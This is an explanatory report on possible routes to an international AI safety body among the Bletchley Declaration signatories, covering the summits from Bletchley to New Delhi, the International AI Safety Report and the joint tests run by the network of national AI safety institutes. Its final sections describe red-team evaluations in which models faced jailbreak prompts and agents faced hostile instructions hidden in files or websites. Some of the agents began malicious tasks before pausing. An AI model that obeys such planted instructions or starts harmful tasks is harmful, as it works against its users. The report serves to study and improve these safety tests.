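# Routes to an international AI safety body among the Bletchley Declaration signatories

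## What the Bletchley signatories agreed, and what an international body would need

The Bletchley Declaration is a political statement about the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories promised to cooperate on AI safety but did not create an organisation to do so, and governments and researchers still disagree about whether the world needs one and how to build it. Much of that disagreement depends on what the signatories agreed and what an international body consists of.

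### The text of the Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI and with familiar harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Its main subject is frontier AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could do comparable harm. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a frontier model of 2023 may no longer qualify. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the event, told British MPs that the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the negotiations began (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023, transcript).

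The signatories warned that people may misuse a model on purpose and that a model may act against what its makers and users intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies in response, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of frontier AI, but only went as far as to "encourage" transparency. They also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety.

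The network is the closest thing in the text to an institution, but the resemblance is slight. The signatories named no members, tasks or host for it. They said it would include and complement collaborations already under way. They also said four times that they would cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". A government that wanted a new organisation could argue that it counts as one of the "other relevant initiatives", but no fair reader would call this a founding clause.

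According to the official list, the European Union and 28 countries signed the declaration. The countries are France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa; Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific. New Zealand joined later, on 23 October 2024. Russia is not on the list.

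### A communiqué and a treaty

When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the Declaration was binding, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be governed by international law. Once it is in force, each party must do what it agreed to do, and the others have a legal claim if it doesn't. A party that wants to leave normally has to follow an agreed procedure, and many countries need their parliament's consent before they can join. A political statement has none of these features, so a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment and some loss of trust.

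The verbs in an international text usually show whether it is binding. In the Declaration the signatories "affirm", "resolve", "welcome" and "encourage", and the word "shall" never appears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that researchers published two years later, does use "shall". Under its third article the parties form a coalition which "shall implement this Agreement and its provisions", including those on international verification.

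There were good reasons to choose the weaker form. Clifford had joined the responsible department only ten weeks before he gave evidence, and he said that the negotiators had to keep the text relatively high-level. In return, they got both the United States and China to sign it. It is hard to imagine a treaty being agreed on that timetable. The drawback showed in 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by international lawyers, describes this as a sharp turn, after which both institutes concentrated on security risks alone. Nothing in the Declaration obliged either government to keep its institute as it was.

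A separate deal on the summit's second day was narrower and in some ways more important. Nine AI developers agreed with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The British hosts did not invite China to that session. Clifford said this was because Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad, western companies did not serve customers in China, and such intrusive testing required countries with a record of security cooperation. He thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, though he hoped that standards might converge. China therefore signed the statement of concern but was not part of the only arrangement that gave governments access to models. That arrangement was voluntary, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

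### The demand for a global institution

Some politicians had wanted much more. The Labour MP Darren Jones made his case on 22 May in the House of Commons debate *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023). At the end of April, he had written to ministers asking Britain to bring together Canada, the United States and, as far as possible, China to work on safely testing the most advanced AI. He doubted that existing forums could build the shared physical or digital facilities that such testing might need. On the day of the debate, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had called for a new intergovernmental organisation to oversee high-risk AI, and Jones suggested it would be great if that organisation was based in Britain.

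By August Jones had become less ambitious. In UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023), he judged a regulator with enforcement powers unlikely because the Americans would not let one direct US businesses while they feared that China would do as it pleased. He instead proposed a club of the most advanced AI nations, modelled on the G7, that would include China and the technology companies. Agreement on this club was the "minimum level of success" he expected from the summit.

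By Jones's own measure, then, a summit that should have begun a global institution yielded a national one. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had in fact announced the British institute on 26 October, several days before the delegates met, as Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reported at the time. Nor had Sunak promised anything grander. According to the New Statesman (2023), he told senior MPs in July that Britain was a "long way from" creating an AI counterpart to the International Energy Agency. (The magazine may have meant the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate that people more often hold up as a model.)

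The national institute had an international purpose. The UK government defined the institute's mission in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and promised to make its work available to the world. Officials told MPs that it had £100 million for that spending period, with funding at the same level to the end of the decade. But the British government alone appoints its staff, pays for it and can change its remit, which it later did.

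Jones was not alone. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* recorded that South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations on the summit's first day. The signatories knew of the idea but left it out of the declaration.

### The parts of an international body

Calls for "a global institution" are often vague about what it would consist of. An organisation that can act in its own right, and not merely host meetings, usually has six parts, most of which did not exist after Bletchley.

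| Part | What it is | What the signatories had after Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The tasks and powers that the founders give the body | A shared agenda, with no body to carry it out |
| Members | The states that belong, and the terms on which others may join or leave | A list of endorsers, and a wish to involve more countries |
| Legal personality | The capacity to sign contracts and agreements, employ staff and hold property in the body's own name | None |
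| Secretariat | The permanent staff that runs the body between its members' meetings | None for the Declaration |
| Budget | Money that members owe or volunteer, and a rule for sharing the cost | None in common |
| Voting rule | How members decide: by consensus, by majority, or with a veto for some | None |

An international body would need legal personality to sign model access agreements in its own name and answer for any leak. Clifford described the British institute's access agreements with developers as hugely complex, because they touched on trade secrets, intellectual property and security. A body without legal personality would have to ask a host government or another organisation to sign for it, and a Chinese developer, for example, would then be handing its model to that government or organisation.

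The voting rule matters just as much. If members decide by consensus, the United States and China each hold a veto, and the body may never criticise either. Majority voting removes the veto but gives both countries a reason not to join.

Governments can do useful work together with only some of the parts of an international body. The Bletchley countries commissioned a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI from a panel under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Each of the 28 countries could nominate an expert, and Clifford expected the British technology department to supply a small secretariat. The panel had a clear task and people to do it, but it was not created by treaty and was not a legal entity.

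The 2025 draft treaty is at the far end of the scale. It provides for an Executive Council for oversight and a technical body with seven divisions, including chip tracking, research controls, finance and legal compliance. Its drafters call the United States and China the preeminent powers in AI and acknowledge that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and has a contested status, complicates the design.

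### What such a body could do, and on what legal footing

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper from the months before the summit, sorts the possible work of international bodies into eight functions and matches them to four institutional models. Two of the functions, building frontier AI jointly and spreading access to it, go well beyond safety. Six functions recur in proposals for a safety body, and some need considerably more legal backing than others.

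Scientific assessment means gathering the research, weighing it and reporting to governments. This needs only a political statement, as Bengio's report shows. The weakness of this work is its speed. The Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether a text that 28 nominees had to agree on would be out of date by the time it came out. Clifford answered that the organisers had pushed for the next summit in six months rather than twelve for that reason.

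Standards need different arrangements depending on whether they are voluntary or compulsory. Governments can publish common definitions, test methods and risk thresholds as advice, and the G7 did something similar in October 2023 with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* pointed out that even a loose group of institutes would need to agree on thresholds and test procedures before its results meant the same thing everywhere. To make standards compulsory, each country has to put them into its own law, and a treaty becomes useful because each will want assurance that the others have done the same.

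Model evaluation is the testing of what a particular system can do and whether its safeguards hold. It began voluntarily. At first the British institute tested models through the kind of access the public would have, without asking for their weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. But a developer can refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the record of the Commons debate a week after the summit, Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would compel a new company to join the scheme or stop an existing one from leaving. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that legislation would take about a year and that the next models would arrive within six months. That was a fair reason to start without a law, but it did not answer his question. A treaty alone would not compel companies either, because treaties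 bind states and the models belong to companies, so the states would have to promise to legislate at home.

Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that a government would have to act if testing showed a model to be dangerous, but "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

Incident reporting is the prompt sharing of information when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Governments could start exchanging reports on a common form now, under a political agreement. But companies have most reason to hide the incidents that others most need to hear about. A duty to report, with penalties for not reporting and protection for confidential material, requires binding law, though matching national laws might be enough without a treaty.

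Verification is stricter because an outside party checks that a state or company is doing what it has promised. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions licences built into the hardware that could reveal unauthorised code running on AI chips. Governments are unlikely to accept such controls, or let foreign inspectors into their data centres, without a binding text on what the inspectors may see and who else must accept the same checks. However, a central organisation is less essential than it seems. The drafters of the 2025 agreement note that the parties themselves carried out verification under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START arms-reduction treaties. Their own scheme gives a central body only the few functions that they think cannot be left to the parties.

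Enforcement means a breach has consequences, from a formal finding to sanctions or an order to stop. States can shame one another without a treaty, but a body that gives orders needs legal authority from the states concerned. Jones's doubt about American consent matters most here. A policymaker familiar with the AI negotiations told CSIS after the summit that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and that the voluntary texts were a way to agree on a common language first.

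### The routes

The signatories have five routes to a body that could do some of this. They could formally recognise the Network, the group of national institutes launched in November 2024, by giving it a charter or a permanent secretariat. They could found a new agency by treaty, or create an institution under the United Nations. They could set up a smaller body that only evaluates models and collects incident reports. Or they could join the organisation that China plans to lead from Shanghai. For any of these routes to work, both the United States and China would have to take part, and the body would have to get access to the models and survive a change of government in a country it depends on.

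## How the summits shaped the proposals

The Bletchley Park summit was the first of four government summits on AI, and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The signatories have no other regular meeting of their own, so a government that wanted them to found a safety body would most likely propose it at one of these summits. None of the four has founded such a body, but the first two started a scientific report and the Network, which both continue today.

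### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley summit produced the Declaration, the commission for the scientific report and the voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Only ten countries and the European Union signed its leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, which set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. They agreed to create or expand AI safety institutes, and in a separate statement of intent on safety science they promised to connect the institutes' work, which led to the Network.

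China attended but did not sign. Brookings found the reason unclear but suggested that Beijing might be wary of arrangements it saw as promoting a Western view of AI governance. However, the Chinese company Zhipu was one of 16 technology companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to deploy a model that exceeded that level. Brookings thought Zhipu's signature was probably a test that would let Chinese regulators see what happened when a leading company joined but the government did not.

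Brookings also found these commitments vaguer than those the White House had obtained from AI companies on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content. The promise to set risk thresholds was new, and Brookings hoped it would lead to a common approach worldwide. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments appointed nobody to check them.

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. The Swiss foreign ministry later drew the contrast in a paper for its cabinet, EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026): unlike Bletchley and Seoul, Paris did not concentrate on risks and safety. The French government used the occasion to launch Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, China among them, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. (The Paris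 Call of November 2026 is a different text.)

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned the delegates that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. If both governments meant what they said, the Americans feared too much governance and the British wanted a firmer text, so it is not clear that any single redraft would have satisfied both.

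India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that its organisers billed it as the first in the global south, and that it drew hundreds of thousands of participants and representatives of more than 100 countries. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), observers expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China among its endorsers.

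The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) groups its aims under seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science and wider access to computing resources. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. In one short passage on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers favour voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and the usual verb is "take note of".

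The declaration's endorsers took note of an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, through which research bodies are to pool their AI capabilities, and recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. A safety institute might find the Commons useful, but the endorsers gave neither new structure a budget, a staff or any right to ask a developer for access to a model. Companies made separate voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

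India's list of endorsers has 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list includes Russia, which was absent from Bletchley, and 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye.

| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | United States | China | Britain | What it started |
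|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scientific report; voluntary testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | The Network; company safety commitments |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary platforms for tools, research and skills |

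The United States and China have endorsed the same main text twice. At Bletchley they agreed to a warning about catastrophic harm, which shows that they can agree on a text that addresses safety. Neither text requires a government to take any specific action.

### Why each summit began afresh

The host government chooses the summit's name and theme, runs the negotiations and pays most of the costs. Afterwards, its officials return to other work and the next host assembles a new team. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes how the focus changed as a result, from existential risk at Bletchley to innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi.

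Even the choice of host is improvised. The Swiss government confirmed in *AI Summit 2027*, a Federal Council press release of 28 January 2026, that it intended to hold the next summit, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting three weeks later. An organisation with members and a voting rule would normally choose a host long in advance.

The New Delhi text contains no reference to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul company commitments, the Network or the scientific report. Its endorsers neither withdrew nor reviewed any earlier promise. If one of the 16 companies failed to publish its framework, no official was responsible for raising it at the next summit.

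The series has drifted away from safety, but it is hard to tell whether this arrangement is to blame. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* calls New Delhi a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and the wording of the declarations supports this. Politics changed at the same time, however. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and a permanent staff in Paris would have had no power to make his vice-president sign the declaration. The agenda had also begun to widen in Seoul, when Britain was still co-host and Joe Biden was still president. Brookings warned in 2024 that keeping the process focused on safety would be difficult, and key to its success.

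Rotating the host made the change very easy, because France didn't have to close a safety programme or outvote anyone to hold a summit about something else. The two projects with staff, the Network and the scientific report, fared better. Both outlasted the Paris summit because officials in national institutes kept working on them whatever the host's theme was. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that permanent staff would have preserved some of the safety work, though not the governments' enthusiasm for it.

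### The case for a wider agenda

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their governments can do little but watch at a summit about catastrophic risks from a few foreign companies. They have more immediate worries, such as whether their citizens will be able to afford AI or will lose jobs to it. Fortune noted that many people went to New Delhi hoping to find a way for middle powers to shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits.

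Some supporters of a wider agenda also want firmer commitments than any summit has produced. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes consultations in which five regional groups discussed priorities for the 2027 summit. Human rights came up first in every region, and participants wanted them treated as a concrete and binding framework. They also considered which accountability mechanisms would make the commitments meaningful. People who worry mainly about extreme risks want such mechanisms too.

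The summits' breadth has clearly helped attract endorsers, whose number more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but it has not added substance. When 91 parties have to agree on seven subjects, each subject gets one uncontroversial paragraph. This is less of a problem for a declaration of principles than for a safety body, which needs precise agreement from the few countries where frontier developers are based. A wide summit could still give such a body some legitimacy once a smaller group has worked out the details.

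### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that the Bletchley countries commissioned is the only product of the summits that resembles a standing institution. Yoshua Bengio and his writers produced an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

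The International AI Safety Report is limited to summarising what researchers know about the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the techniques for reducing them. It makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and independent experts write the text. A panel of government nominees comments on drafts. For the 2025 edition, the panel included members from 30 countries, among them the United States and China, and from the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The British AI institute provides the secretariat.

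The writers have the last word on the content, so a nominee can object to a finding but cannot hold up the report. This largely answers Aaron Bell's worry about delay, but speed remained a problem. Brookings had argued that climate assessments were a poor template because AI changes much faster than the climate, and it wanted something more iterative and less formal. Bengio's team moved in that direction in October and November 2025 by publishing two short updates between the annual editions.

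The American government declined to back the 2026 edition of the report, as Bengio confirmed when it was published. The report came out anyway because no government can veto it. That independence is valuable, but the American refusal also shows how little the report binds anyone, since a government that dislikes the exercise can stop taking part.

The report's future was uncertain from the start because its original mandate was short. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out what might follow it. Their proposals came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford University's Martin School held in July 2024. They argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. Including every country increases political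 support but slows the process. Covering every topic would satisfy more audiences but make the work less coherent. Relying only on peer-reviewed research makes a report rigorous but excludes the newest information, which developers keep private.

Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad report over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Independent scientists would continue to write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They thought the UN could take on both, but that this would endanger the annual report's speed, focus and independence. They also advised against asking the UN for a purely technical report led by scientists, because it might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government participation brings. The two teams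 could share some advisers or staff and observe each other's meetings.

The annual report would need a permanent host, and they identified three candidates. The Network was the logical successor to the British-led effort, but its own future was unsettled. The OECD had a good record with similar work, but its membership was somewhat exclusive and did not include China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less entangled in geopolitics but had weaker funding. Britain might have to keep producing the report until one of them was ready to take over.

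Britain still runs the annual report. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel, so something like the first half of the plan exists, but none of the three candidates has taken over the report. Pouget and colleagues recommended the current arrangement as a stopgap, and it has become the normal one. It works well as long as the British government is willing to pay for it, and that government has already narrowed the remit of the institute that houses the secretariat.

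### A permanent secretariat for the series

The summits could also have their own secretariat. Host countries would still take turns, but a small permanent staff would record what governments and companies had promised, ask them each year what they had done about it, publish the replies and help the next host with its draft. The secretariat could also house the scientific report. An existing international organisation could employ the staff, so the signatories would not need a treaty to create the posts.

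Switzerland has not announced any such plan for Geneva, but it has shown interest in the underlying problem. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the summit, said in July 2026 that his country wanted to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". The hosts have also begun to help one another. Swiss officials prepared their bid in close collaboration with India, and ETV Bharat's *Switzerland To Host Next Edition Of AI Summit* (2026) reports President Guy Parmelin's statement that the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, would be a partner for Geneva. The G20 group of large economies, which has no permanent secretariat, similarly has its previous, current and next hosts coordinate with one another.

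Cooperation of this kind costs almost nothing, but it relies on each host caring about the last one's work. A secretariat would be more durable because, if several countries funded it, it would survive a change of government in any one of them. The United States and China might both tolerate it, since both endorsed the New Delhi text and a small record-keeping staff would not threaten anyone. The most useful thing it could produce is a published list of unkept promises, but they would probably object to that most. A secretariat would not by itself secure access to models, though it could circulate what the national institutes chose to share.

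Hosts would also have to give up some control over the agenda. A government pays for a summit partly because it can shape the event, and France or India might not have volunteered to host someone else's agenda. One compromise would be for the secretariat to prepare one session on frontier AI safety at every summit and leave the rest to the host.

### Plans for Geneva

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, announced the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs. The Federal Council wants private sponsors to contribute but has ruled out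 giving them any influence over the agenda or the political outcome.

Switzerland appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the 2027 Geneva summit. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of a scientific institution that many governments jointly own and fund. Her job is to shape the summit's direction, bring in senior participants and encourage initiatives that might result. The programme is not fixed. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the event page of the Swiss communications office OFCOM, describes a framework open to new developments and a series of preparatory meetings called "Road to Geneva".

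Heads of state and government will not meet at the 2027 Geneva summit. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that the reason was cost. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), Rösti has presented the format as a way to have "concrete" discussions and wants the ministers responsible for AI to attend, along with representatives of the earlier hosts. Ministers who know the subject may well negotiate better than presidents would, but they are less likely to have the authority to commit their countries to a new institution.

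Rösti does not seem to be aiming for one. He told journalists in July that it was up to the United Nations to set a minimum framework for governing AI, and that there should be "not too much" regulation (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)). In September he said the goal for Geneva was a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to negotiate anything unfinished. If the Emirati hosts take up the Geneva text in 2028, they would at least be building on an earlier summit's work instead of starting from scratch, as has been the practice.

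In October, politicians from every group in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, argued that being a good host was not enough. They called for the summit to centre on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, as Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reported.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed a motion telling the Swiss government to use the Geneva summit to begin work on a binding international agreement to control the severe risks of very capable AI. In November, the government opposed the motion, although it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Six days later, it said it was willing to accept a different set of motions. These would have it press in Geneva for internationally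 agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, and support the development of an international network with shared safety standards and independent evaluation and verification.

The Federal Council gave no reasons for accepting the motions (cash.ch, *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*). Switzerland apparently will not use its summit to start a treaty, but it might use it to strengthen a network of evaluators. The National Council has yet to vote on the motions, and the upper house would also have to approve them before they bound the government.

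## The network of national institutes as it works now

The Swiss motions call for an international network with shared safety standards and independent evaluation. The Network already does some of this. Its ten members have tested AI models together three times and published a common guide to evaluation. But its founders gave it no staff, no budget and no right to access models, so each member has only the access its own government can get from developers.

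### Members and mission

Nine countries and the European Union launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a forum for technical expertise. Its four priorities were to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret test results, and help countries at every level of development take part.

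The members qualified each of the four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and promised to act only in line with their existing mandates. A member can therefore withhold its test results without breaking a promise.

Nobody has joined or left since, and the British institute's July 2026 list has the same ten names. Germany and Italy had joined the agreement in Seoul, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* noted in 2024, but neither has a seat of its own. Fourteen of the 28 Bletchley countries, including China and India, are neither members nor represented through the European Union. The mission statement has no procedure for them to apply.

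### Ten institutes with different jobs

The European Union's AI Office is the only member that is also a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which has rules for advanced models, while the other institutes mainly do research, test models and give advice. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, thought this double role might make it harder for the office to win developers' trust, and suggested leaving the safety research to a new institution.

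Budgets differ just as much. In 2024, according to the think tank, the American institute had $10 million for the year and depended on Congress for more, while the British institute had £100 million. The AI Office had started with €46.5 million. Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Singapore had given 50 million Singapore dollars to the research centre that became its institute. The Japanese and French figures were unclear. Britain has since added to its lead. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, a Greek news report of September 2026, puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power for running tests.

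The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and other parts of the government can overrule it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, directed CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was expected to go on testing models internally. Even if the Network's members agree that evaluators should be open about their results, CAISI may not be free to follow that advice.

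### The three joint tests

The joint tests are the most practical work the members have done together. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published reports to establish what each institute did.

| Exercise | Led by | Models tested | Languages | Members known to have run models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark | United States, Britain, Singapore |
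| February 2025 (languages and cybersecurity) | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | 10 | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 (agents) | Singapore, Britain | Two unnamed models in the fraud and data-leakage tests | 9 | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

In the pilot, the three leading institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Llama is an open-weight model, which means its developer, Meta, lets anyone download and run it. The American institute ran the benchmark with 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members contributed "input", but the report does not say which ones.

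The second exercise was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the language tests and was published in January 2026, eleven months after the exercise. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, including Farsi, Korean, Malay and Telugu, though some translations were partial. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed the answers.

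The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model would begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway. The two models' results also differed, by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

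Some of these differences came from the test itself. English names left in a translated prompt mixed the languages, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom readers elsewhere would not know. One of the two models officially supported only English. The automated judge was another source of error. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Vij and colleagues observed that models tend to avoid refusing directly in Japanese because it would seem impolite, which may have made refusals harder for the judge to recognise.

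The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, described it in another paper of January 2026. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader.)

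To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden hostile instruction. In a third group, the user made an innocent request that carried a hidden risk, such as asking the agent to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

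The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average, with a range of 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller one passed 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. The best of these results was below the worst category in the earlier test of conversation, although the models and topics had changed. The scores reflect competence as well as danger, because an agent also failed the innocent but risky tasks if it could not work the tools, and agents failed to complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. Each model was run only once per language, and three tasks could move a score by two percentage points.

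The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the judges classed a user's instruction to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The reviewers failed the agent because it had started the task, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Translators caused further failures when they changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on.

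These findings matter to anyone who hopes that one country could accept another's test results. The institutes had the same tasks and detailed common instructions, but their results still depended on the translation, the judge and the reviewer. They had expected some of this variation. Seah and colleagues say the purpose was to find problems with the methods, and the models' scores were secondary.

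The work was also unevenly shared. Singapore and Britain led all three exercises, and in each one the leading institutes ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Joint testing now depends largely on these two institutes being willing to organise it. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. The reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and they cannot show whether Canada and Kenya would have wanted a larger role.

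The United States helped lead the pilot, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise and took no part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026.

### A new name and a British coordinator

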